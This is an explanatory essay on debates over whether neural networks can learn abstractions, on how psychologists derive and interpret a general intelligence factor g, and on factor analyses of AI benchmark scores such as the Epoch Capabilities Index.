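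Suppose a program stores the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and joins the points with straight lines, as many neural networks roughly do. Asked for the square of 4.5, it returns 20.5, close to the correct 20.25. Asked for the square of 20, it extends its last line and returns 290 instead of 400. Giving it points at every tenth of a unit would cut its largest error between 0 and 10 from 0.25 to 0.0025, but its answer for 20 would improve only to 299. A program that had learned to multiply a number by itself would get both squares right.

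Chollet gives similar examples from real models. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes, because it has not learned the exact procedure for carrying digits. In the months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The web is full of the trick question that compares one kilo of each. Developers later corrected that answer, so it is evidence about an early model, not current ones.

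The universal approximation theorem might seem to answer Chollet because it shows that networks can, in principle, approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs. For any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function over the whole range. The example of the squares shows why this is plausible, since enough short straight lines can follow any continuous curve as closely as one likes.

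But the theorem guarantees a good approximation only within the chosen range, and the network may be impractically large. It also doesn't show that training will find the right weights, or even that the data are enough to determine the right function. For example, x² and x² + 5 sin(πx) have the same value at every whole number, but at 4.5 the first is 20.25 and the second is 25.25. Networks can approximate either function, so a learner that has seen only whole numbers needs something like Occam's razor to choose between them. Chollet similarly says that a suitable network may exist for a task and still not be learnable.

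Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, goes further and argues that AGI cannot emerge from current kinds of network at any scale, because they are "static function approximators". But a function can also describe a student who turns exam questions into answers, so being describable by one rules out very little. If there is an obstacle, it is that the networks are static, an assumption Chollet's argument also depends on.

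That assumption has become less accurate. A model that writes out its reasoning applies its fixed curve repeatedly to text that includes its earlier steps, so it can carry one digit at a time. Chollet accepts that systems changed in 2024, when they began to search through possible solutions, or even adjust their own parameters, while working on a test problem. He credits o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed that December, with signs of genuine fluid intelligence, though at enormous cost. He now argues mainly against scaling in the narrow sense.

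The argument also has a gap even for a single pass through the network, because how far an input is from the training data depends on how one measures distance. A picture of two identical cats and a picture of two identical teapots are far apart pixel by pixel. But if the network's inner layers respond to whether the two halves of a picture match, both pictures produce nearly the same activity there, and a curve fitted to that activity will work for teapots after training on cats. Describing a network as a curve is not enough to predict which inner representation it will learn.

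### Abstraction by discarding detail

In *Empiricism without magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner explained how a vision network could come to have such a representation. The empiricists John Locke and David Hume held that general ideas come from experience of particular things, but their critics complained that nobody had explained how. A general idea of a triangle, for example, has to cover triangles of every shape, yet people have only seen triangles with particular shapes. Buckner argued that convolutional networks supply the missing mechanism, which he called transformational abstraction.

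A convolutional network slides the same small filter across every part of a picture. Suppose a filter for vertical edges, applied to a picture of a cat, gives the responses 0, 0, 0.9 and 0 at four neighbouring positions. A unit in the next layer passes on only the largest, 0.9. If the cat shifts slightly, so that the responses become 0, 0.9, 0 and 0, the unit still passes on 0.9. The network has kept the edge but discarded its exact position. Over many layers, it can discount much of the variation in angle, size and pose in the same way, so that quite different pictures of cats produce similar activity. The general idea of a triangle would then be a pattern of activity that stays much the same whichever triangle is in view, and having that idea would not require picturing a triangle with no particular shape.

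This is a good argument that learning from examples can produce general categories, although the engineers help by choosing a design that discounts position. It is a weaker argument that such learning can produce an understanding of relations, such as sameness. A network that has discarded all the differences between two cats can recognise both as cats but cannot tell whether they are the same cat, because that requires comparing the details it discarded.

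Chollet draws a similar distinction between two kinds of abstraction. One groups things by likeness, as when someone who has seen many beetles forms a prototype of each type. The other finds exactly the same structure in different things, as when a programmer notices that two functions do the same job. He thinks deep learning is very good at the first and has almost no ability to do the second, though he admits that the two lie on a spectrum. The bee model and the pre-trained vision network that learned "same" and "different" suggest that "almost no" is too strong, at least for simple relations.

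### Prediction, causes and world models

Another argument for scaling is that text describes a world, so a system that predicts text well enough must model whatever produced it. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, Yann LeCun describes this as the whole idea behind training by prediction, though his own hopes were for video.

Addition shows when accurate prediction requires more than memorization. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and a large network could store all the answers. For ten-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10^19, far too many to store, so a system that always predicted the answer correctly would need some procedure for adding. Storage helps less as the data become more varied. But this conclusion holds only for nearly perfect prediction, because a model that is right most of the time may be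 using a collection of rough rules.

Even very good predictions can come from the wrong model. LeCun gives the example of astronomers who, for centuries, predicted the paths of the planets quite well with the Earth at the centre of their model. They needed complicated rules to explain why some planets appeared to move backwards, which became easy to explain once astronomers put the Sun at the centre. Accurate prediction shows that a system has found some regularity in the data, but not that it has found the process that produced the data. Evidence from inside a network can help show whether it has.

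LeCun thinks predicting text is the wrong task. To plan, a system needs what he calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. The system can then try out actions in the model before choosing one. He argues that a system cannot learn such a model by predicting every detail of what its sensors will record, because too much of that detail is unpredictable. A language model can give a probability to each token in a finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

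His alternative, JEPA, trains one network to turn its input into a simpler representation and another to make predictions within that representation. He compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, amount and temperature but leaves out the positions of individual molecules. The difficulty is stopping the first network from giving every input the same representation, which would make prediction easy but useless.

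The problem with video does not carry over to text, as LeCun acknowledges. He admits he was surprised by how well prediction works for language. His case against language models therefore depends on two further claims, that they don't search for solutions and that they fail on questions unlike those in their training. He concedes that some systems now generate many candidate answers and select among them, but calls this a very primitive form of search. Tests are needed to show how much such systems can do. LeCun is also committed to the alternative and says he is devoting all his efforts to it.

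JEPA is itself a neural network that learns by predicting. So if LeCun is right, pattern recognition can yield abstractions, provided engineers choose a better thing to predict.

In *Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017), the psychologist Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued that people build causal models of the world, which help them learn from very few examples. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't start one. Someone who had only recorded barometer readings and storms could not, in general, learn this from the correlation. A language model, however, could learn about causes from its training text, which includes reports from people who have intervened and seen what happened. This does not establish that it can use that knowledge on an unfamiliar problem.

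A fair comparison of how many examples people and networks need has to count what each learner knew beforehand. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* reports a study in which people learned new objects from fewer than ten examples faster than the strongest convolutional networks did, but the people already had years of visual experience. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that a network can also acquire expectations from training on many related tasks that help it with new ones.

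### The record of general methods

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues from history instead. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he says that building researchers' own knowledge into AI systems helps for a while but later holds back progress. As computation gets cheaper, these systems are overtaken by general methods that can use more of it. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

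Sutton's argument rests on an impressive track record, but he chose the cases and does not count the general methods that got more computation and still failed. Chess and Go also have fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can practice against itself as often as its computers allow, which is not possible for many other problems.

Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, so his lesson doesn't favour pattern recognition alone. By his account, learning played little part in the 1997 chess victory. He also notes that modern vision systems still build in convolution and a few other assumptions. The history supports scaling in the broad sense much more than in the narrow sense. It also concerns which methods work best, and those methods could still fall short of general intelligence.

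A 2026 commentary on Econlib discusses Sutton's essay alongside a model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which scale raises average performance but surprising failures persist. Gans compares a system's knowledge to a set of known points with gaps between them. If one gap has length 1 and another has length 9, the average gap is 5, but nine out of ten random questions will fall in the longer one, so the average question falls in a gap of length 8.2. Users can therefore meet more trouble than they would expect from the average gap. The model is theoretical and does not measure AI systems, but it shows how Sutton could be right about average performance and Chollet about the failures.

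### Which impossibility claims survive

A finite set of examples cannot by itself determine the right answer to every new case, no matter how many parameters a model has. We also cannot infer whether a system will recombine what it has learned just from the fact that it is a neural network. A network that answers in a single pass cannot carry out a procedure that requires more successive steps than it has layers. If it writes out its reasoning, it can carry out more steps, up to the length of reasoning it can produce.

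These claims show that training is not guaranteed to produce abstractions or general ability, but a particular trained network may still have acquired them. People also learn from finite experience, and Lake and Baroni's volunteers broke the rules of the invented language in about a fifth of their answers. None of the arguments establishes what training produces, which a critic would need to know to show that a network cannot do what people do.

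Tests have to establish how far from its training data a system can still apply a rule, how many examples it needs to learn a new one, and whether systems that do well in one subject also tend to do well in others.

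## Finding a general factor in human test scores

People who do better than average on one kind of mental test tend to do better than average on others. For example, scores on vocabulary, mental arithmetic and copying patterns with coloured blocks all correlate positively with one another. Psychologists call this tendency the positive manifold. They calculate the general factor, or g, from these correlations using a family of methods called factor analysis.

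### Four tests that all correlate at 0.5

In a hypothetical example, a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, mental rotation and memory, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Researchers first put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Each test then has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the four tests have a total variance of 4.

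Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. The tests here are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of 1/2. The variance of a plain sum is the four variances plus twice the correlation of each of the six pairs, or 4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 10. Halving every score divides this by 4, which gives the first eigenvalue, 2.5. This is 62.5% of the total variance of 4, and the other three components each account for an equal part of the rest. If the tests were uncorrelated, each of the four components would account for 25%.

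The one-factor model assumes that each score is a loading multiplied by the person's g, plus a part specific to that test. It also assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, so two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If every correlation is 0.5 and the loadings are equal, each loading is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for, in this case 50%.

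The first component accounts for more of the variance than the factor because it is a sum of the test scores. It therefore includes some of what is specific to each test, which the factor model excludes. The gap shrinks as the number of tests grows, because each test's specific part counts for less in the sum. If all the tests correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 55% of the variance with ten tests and 51% with forty.

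Either method gives each person a score. Take a woman who is one standard deviation above average in vocabulary and arithmetic, average in rotation and two standard deviations above average in memory. Weights of 1/2 give her a component score of 2. The component has a standard deviation of 1.58 (the square root of 2.5), so she is 1.26 standard deviations above average. In the factor model, psychologists can only estimate g, which is not a sum of test scores. The best weights are about 0.28 per test, which puts her 1.13 standard deviations above average. This estimate is lower because some of her high total probably comes from the parts specific to each test. Across the group, the estimates correlate with g at 0.89, so two people with identical results could still differ in g.

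A man who scored exactly one standard deviation above average on all four tests would get the same g score as this woman, although her abilities are uneven. Both scores also depend on who else took the tests.

### From one factor to a hierarchy

The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this way of thinking in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). His data included schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart. The correlations ranged from 0.83, between classics and French, to 0.40, between music and pitch. If a single general factor, g, accounts for these correlations, the correlation between classics and music should be about 0.62, the product of their loadings on g (0.96 and 0.65). The actual figure was 0.63. Spearman took g to be more than a statistic and, according to Science News'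 *Essence of g*, thought it tapped into "mental energy".

His model has the merit of being testable. If one factor produces all the correlations, then for any four tests, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 multiplied by the correlation between tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 multiplied by the correlation between tests 2 and 4. Larger and more varied collections of tests did not fit this rule. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) doubts that anyone still seriously defends the original theory.

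The rule fails when some tests have more in common than g. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, two spatial tests also correlate at 0.7, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.4. The first product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the second is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Yet the first principal component of this table accounts for 62.5% of the variance, the same as when every correlation was 0.5. A large first component is therefore not evidence that one factor is enough.

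The American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a method for extracting several factors at once, and in 1938 he proposed seven primary mental abilities in place of g. He first treated his factors as independent, but a reanalysis showed that a general factor could also account for his results. He later allowed the factors to correlate, which made room for g again, because a factor analysis of correlated factors can produce a general factor. In the example with verbal and spatial tests, the two factors correlate at about 0.57, and a general factor one level above them can account for that correlation.

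By 1941 Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, had split general ability into two kinds. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, such as choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Crystallized ability is the use of acquired knowledge, such as the meanings of words. Cattell and his student John Horn added other broad abilities, including visual and quantitative reasoning, speed of inspection and fluency of recall, but did not place a general factor, g, above them.

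Johnson and Bouchard (2005) describe two difficulties for the theory of fluid and crystallized ability. Its supporters used it to argue against g mainly because they believed that different sets of tests would yield different general factors, but three widely known sets did not. The theory also implied that genes influence fluid ability more than crystallized ability, which later research has repeatedly contradicted. The distinction between the two abilities is still used to classify tests.

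John Carroll brought the two traditions together in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), a survey and reanalysis of earlier factor-analytic studies. He put g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge below it, and narrow abilities at the base. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines this hierarchy with the broad abilities of Cattell and Horn. A spelling test, for example, measures a narrow ability within a broad one, and the broad abilities correlate with one another. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus on a hierarchy with g at its top. Researchers have since used CHC theory as a checklist for assessing machines.

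### Whether different tests find the same g

Estimates of g's share of the variance in test scores differ partly because people calculate different things. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40–60% for the first principal component of human test scores. Shalizi gives a quarter to two thirds, and typically around a third. Even with the same method, a set of similar tests yields a larger share than a varied one, because similar tests correlate more strongly. By any of these estimates, g leaves a good deal of the variation in people's scores on a given test unexplained.

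If g changed when the tests changed, it would be a product of the test-makers' choices. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) examined this using 42 tests from three batteries, which different groups of psychologists had built on different ideas about the structure of ability. One battery stressed verbal knowledge and finding rules, another stressed visual patterns, and the third was the Wechsler scale, probably the best-known individual intelligence test. The 436 adults who took the tests came from a study of twins reared apart, which also included spouses, relatives and friends.

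For each battery, Johnson and colleagues fitted a separate hierarchy with several broad factors and a g above them. They then calculated how closely the three g factors agreed. The correlations were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, although no task appeared in more than one battery. The loadings of individual tests varied widely:

| Test | What people had to do | Loading on g |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigrees | Work out relationships in a family tree | 0.85 |
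| Vocabulary (three versions) | Choose or explain the meanings of words | 0.81–0.82 |
| Numerical ability | Calculate with fractions, decimals and square roots | 0.75 |
| Raven's matrices | Choose the figure that continues a pattern | 0.67 |
| Digit span | Repeat digits forwards and backwards | 0.52 |
| Picture arrangement | Put pictures in chronological order | 0.39 |
| Lines and dots | Trace a path through a grid of dots | 0.31 |

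Many psychologists consider Raven's matrices the purest test of g, but here vocabulary loaded more highly on g. The researchers caution that they gave the Raven's test in a modified form, without a time limit. The result still shows that a test can have a high loading without measuring fluid ability, since people have to learn the meanings of words.

The sample was unusual, with an average IQ of 118.5 by the norms of 1955, but *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the main result with very different people. It used five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen of similar age. Many of the tests measured perception or dexterity, and few were verbal. The correlations between the g factors were at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. That battery has only four tasks, all similar pattern puzzles. A battery needs varied tasks to measure g well, because otherwise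 whatever is peculiar to one kind of task becomes part of the general factor.

This is strong evidence that g doesn't depend on the choice of battery, and it removes the reason that Cattell and Horn's followers gave for leaving g out. But when Johnson and colleagues replaced each battery's hierarchy with a single factor, the model fitted the data clearly worse. They estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, and they warn against treating the rest as noise, because other tests can measure much of it reliably.

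### What g predicts in school and work

In children, the general factor from cognitive tests correlates strongly with the general factor from school achievement tests, at about 0.83 on average, and the correlation tends to rise with age. A single test predicts a single grade less well, because it contains measurement error that the factor analysis largely removes. The two kinds of test also overlap in content. A child who reads a lot will do better on vocabulary in an intelligence test and on reading in an achievement test, and the correlation alone can't show which ability helped the other.

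The correlation between general mental ability and job performance is lower, and psychologists dispute its size. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at 0.51 in 1998, and Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022. The dispute is mainly about how to account for applicants who were not hired. Employers tend to hire applicants with higher scores, so scores vary less among employees than among all applicants, which weakens the correlation. Researchers correct the figure upwards to compensate, and Sackett's group argued that earlier corrections had been too large. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in performance attributed to g, which is about 26% under the older estimate and about 10% under the newer one.

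Test scores are also fairly stable. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that about half the variance in people's scores persists from age 11 to about 80. The 2004 special section adds that measuring specific abilities as well as g improves long-term forecasts. Someone choosing trainee engineers would therefore benefit from considering spatial ability as well as the total score.

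Shalizi accepts that IQ scores have some power to predict grades and salaries, though he thinks people exaggerate it. Predictive power is a good reason to use a score, but he denies that it shows g is a cause. He points out that the sum of people's scores for IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, yet nobody would conclude that a single hidden quality had produced all three.

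### The same correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, showed with dice that the evidence for g could arise without g. If someone throws a handful of dice and then rethrows half of them, the two totals share half their dice and, over many repetitions, correlate at 0.5. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson used this to imitate ten mental tests taken by 36 boys. He and his students threw 145 dice for each boy. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 each counted towards two to five tests. No die counted towards all ten, so there was no general factor, but the results passed Spearman's own check for one.

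Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, but in later versions of the theory they arise by chance. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out and criticises these versions, in which the mind contains many independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If there are 1,000 bonds and each test uses 500, any two tests share about 250, so the expected correlation between them is 250/500, or 0.5. In general, if one test uses a fraction p₁ of the bonds and another a fraction p₂, the expected correlation is √(p₁p₂).

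Four such tests give the same table of 0.5s as the first example, with the same 62.5% for the first component and loadings of 0.71. Here the squared loading, 0.5, is the fraction of bonds that each test uses. With twenty tests, the chance that a particular bond is used in all of them is less than one in a million. The tests would almost certainly have no bond common to all of them, yet every pair would correlate and the analysis would still produce a strong general factor.

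Shalizi simulated a version of this with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 independent abilities. One factor accounted for 47.8% of the variance, and a standard statistical check gave no sign that a second was needed. That share was high; the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. He also points out that, as a matter of algebra, any table with only positive correlations will yield a general factor on which every test loads positively, whatever caused the correlations. The empirical finding about people is the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among their test scores. Even that is partly due to how psychologists build tests, because a new test that didn't correlate with the established ones would have trouble being accepted as a test of intelligence.

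Thomson's model would also produce the near-perfect agreement between batteries. Each test draws at random from the same pool of bonds, so the more tests a battery contains, the better its total reflects the whole pool. If all the tests correlate at 0.5, the totals of two four-test batteries correlate at 0.8, and the totals of two 100-test batteries at 0.99. Johnson and colleagues' method removes the part of each score that is specific to one test, which brings the correlation between the two general factors to 1. Their finding is therefore evidence against the view that g is arbitrary, but not against Thomson's model.

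Tredoux replies that Thomson divided general ability into pieces rather than eliminating it. He argues that each bond is already a small general ability because it can contribute to any test, and that the expected correlation √(p₁p₂) is equivalent to the product of two loadings. *Measuring mental capacity* supports him mathematically, finding the two models statistically indistinguishable, but it also finds that they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. For example, a drug that improved a single g would raise every score, while one that improved a few bonds would raise scores only on the tests that used them.

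In its simplest form, the model implies that a single factor should fit test scores better than it does, since real batteries such as the Wechsler need several. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although they seem likely to share most of their bonds, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare the rest, although losing widely used bonds should impair abilities generally. A defender could answer their first two objections by saying that we can't judge which bonds a test uses from how it looks. But that answer makes the theory hard to test, since nobody has a way of counting bonds.

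### Abilities that help one another

In a third account, the abilities start out separate and become correlated as a child develops. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) call this mutualism in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* and illustrate it with lakes. A lake with clean water may also have more fish and a greater variety of plants, so measures of all three correlate and yield a general factor of lake quality. The correlations don't require a single hidden cause, because the features can support one another. For example, clean water helps the plants, and the plants shelter the fish. Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory.

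The model borrows its mathematics from population biology. Each ability x grows quickly at first and then levels off at a limit K, which differs between people and between abilities. The other abilities speed up its growth:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the rate at which ability i grows, and aᵢ scales that rate. The first term on the right is growth towards the limit Kᵢ. The second adds help from every other ability j, where Mᵢⱼ is how much j helps i. When growth stops, the equation reduces to xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so a person's final level in each ability is that ability's limit plus the help it receives from the others.

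Four abilities are enough to reproduce the first example. Suppose their limits vary equally between people and are unrelated, so a high limit for vocabulary doesn't predict a high limit for arithmetic. If each ability adds 0.16 of its own level to each of the others, the adult levels all correlate at 0.5. Without these additions, the correlations would be zero. A person whose limit for vocabulary was one point higher would end up 1.13 points higher in vocabulary and about 0.27 points higher in each of the other three abilities.

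In this model, the general factor is a real description of adults, but nothing inside them corresponds to it. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) conclude in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutualism is right, looking for g in the genes or the brain is useless. Thomson had made a similar comparison with the cost of living. A price index rises when bread and rent become more expensive, but it doesn't cause those increases.

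The mutualism model is flexible because researchers can choose how much each ability helps each of the others. Van der Maas and colleagues use this flexibility to explain why broad abilities form beneath g, since some abilities may help each other more than they help the rest. But it also makes the model's fit to existing correlations weaker evidence for mutualism. Measuring directly how much abilities help each other would provide better evidence, and researchers have reported two-way effects between vocabulary and reading.

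### Processes that hold up every task

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they attribute the correlations to processes that different tests have in common, but in their theory some processes matter far more than others. Nearly every demanding test uses what psychologists call executive processes, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention, whereas only some tests require knowing words or mentally rotating shapes.

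A weak executive process can block success however strong the other skills are, so the processes also do not simply add up as Thomson's dice did. Say a student solving word problems keeps track of the numbers half the time and, when she does, calculates correctly 90% of the time. She solves 45% of the problems. Perfect calculation would raise this only to 50%, but perfect tracking would raise it to 90%. Weak executive processes limit people in this way on many different tests, so their scores are lower on all of them.

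Digit span results fit this theory well. Repeating digits backwards, which requires people to rearrange them in their heads, loads more highly on g than repeating them forwards. Even Shalizi, a critic of g, thinks that if it corresponds to anything in the psychology of thinking, it is working memory capacity. A critic of the theory could reply that executive processes used in almost every test amount to a general ability. That depends on whether these processes are one capacity or several that can vary independently, which is hard to determine from correlations between ordinary test scores.

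### A summary of scores or a cause of them

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains why tests correlate. Sampling, mutualism and process overlap all accept the first, at least in a limited form, and deny the second. The replications across batteries establish only psychometric g. To support the second kind, researchers need evidence of what happens when an ability changes, because the accounts differ there:

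| Account | Source of the correlations | Expected effect of training that improves only vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Causal g | One capacity behind every test | Other tests stay the same |
| Thomson's sampling | Bonds that tests have in common | Tests that use the improved bonds rise at once |
| Mutualism | Abilities that help each other grow | Other abilities rise later, by smaller amounts |
| Process overlap | Executive processes common to many tests | Little change elsewhere unless the training also improves executive processes |

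Such experiments are difficult because training on one test often teaches tricks that help only on that test, and a failure to transfer could mean that the training never changed the underlying ability. Another approach is to follow children over several years. Mutualism implies that an early gain in one ability should come before gains in others, and that correlations should start low and grow. If one capacity drives all the abilities, they should move together from the start. The order of the gains would be suggestive but not decisive, because a growing child's g might affect some tests more at some ages.

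Family resemblance and brain size do not show which account is right. Parents and children resemble each other in g, but Shalizi shows that they would also do so if g were a sum of thousands of separately inherited abilities. Tredoux reports that brain size correlates with intelligence at about 0.4 among adults, which leaves 84% of the variance unexplained, and a larger brain could just as well hold more bonds. Van der Maas and colleagues list other candidates for a single cause, including mental speed, working memory and the adaptability of neurons. They accept that these play major roles but find that none is generally accepted as the one source of g.

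A summary of many separate causes can still describe something real. In *p, a statistical myth*, Stucchio applies Shalizi's argument to the pressure of a gas. The forces that a gas exerts on pistons of different sizes rise and fall together, but they all come from the impacts of many separate molecules, so by the same reasoning pressure would be a myth too. The comparison is a good one because it shows what psychologists cannot yet do with g. Physicists can heat the gas, measure the rise in pressure at one piston and calculate the force on every other. If a treatment raised people's scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading on g, the case for a causal g would be much stronger, even if g turned out to consist of many parts.

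## Extracting a general factor from AI benchmark scores

The calculation that yields g in people also works on a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Results range from three separate abilities to a single dimension that explains 90% of the variance, partly because researchers chose different models and tests.

### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public benchmark. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors summarised them best. Comprehension, which covers tasks such as answering questions about a passage, accounted for 33% of the variance. Language modelling, or predicting the next token, accounted for 31%. Reasoning, which includes school mathematics and abstract patterns, accounted for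 17%.

The models that had received extra training in following instructions tended to do better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If the training caused both differences, a single score would hide a gain in one ability and a loss in the other.

The three-factor model fitted poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few AI models. It scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, sorted most of the tasks into the same three groups.

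The three factors correlate with each other, so there could still be a general factor above them. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. Applying the one-factor model to these correlations gives loadings of 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling, so the general factor would be almost the same as comprehension. This estimate is rough because, with only 29 models, the true correlation between reasoning and language modelling could easily be zero.

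For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, revised 2024), Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They then assigned 12 tests to four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence.

The categories used for human abilities fitted the AI benchmark scores badly. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, counted as a test of fluid reasoning, but it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and only at 0.45 with a quantitative test in the same category. The planned hierarchy produced negative variances, which are impossible, so Ilić and Gignac replaced it with a general factor for all 12 tests and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. They also had to allow for three pairs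 of tests that correlated more strongly than these factors implied. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

The models' test scores correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ilić and Gignac attribute part of this gap to more reliable measurement, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good human battery and included nothing spatial. But even the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so the models' scores seem unusually highly correlated.

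It is less clear whether the factor should be called intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai define AI by how well a system completes novel tasks, and suggest that current language models may show "artificial achievement" instead. A model could do well on medicine and law because its training text covered both, much as a person can gain a large vocabulary by reading widely. Ilić and Gignac use the neutral term "artificial general ability" and leave the question open in their summary, although Krakauer thinks they favour achievement.

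More recent studies also find a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They see this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. When they gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. In Johnson and colleagues' study of people, Raven's matrices loaded 0.67 on g. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the contrast suggests the factor might look much weaker with a wider choice of tests.

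Krakauer found the strongest factor. His table contains 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of its cells have a score. He therefore based his main analysis on the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

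His counts of the correlations are inconsistent. He reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. Eight benchmarks would form 28 pairs, and he describes a set of eight immediately afterwards. The five benchmarks in the main analysis form 10 pairs. All the correlations he reports are positive, though the one between HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU is only 0.04.

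*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) has the largest sample, with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning problems. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks had in common.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
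| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | A general factor with 66%, plus a narrower one |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | A largest factor with 72% of the common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Not given | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Unclear | A first component with 90% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because Krakauer's component includes some variance specific to each benchmark, while Kearns's figure excludes variance that the tasks do not share.

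### One number for every model

Developers rarely test new models on old benchmarks, and old models may never have taken the new ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gets around these gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

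A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. GPT-4, which has an index value of 125.8, should score about 8%, and GPT-5, at 150, should score 50%. In September 2026 Epoch gave the highest value, 167, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which should score about 85%. Another 17 points of capability would raise the score only to 97%, because the curve flattens as scores approach 100%.

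Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. It can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models connect their benchmarks. For instance, GPT-4 and a new model might share no benchmarks, but a model from 2024 may have scores on some of the benchmarks used for each.

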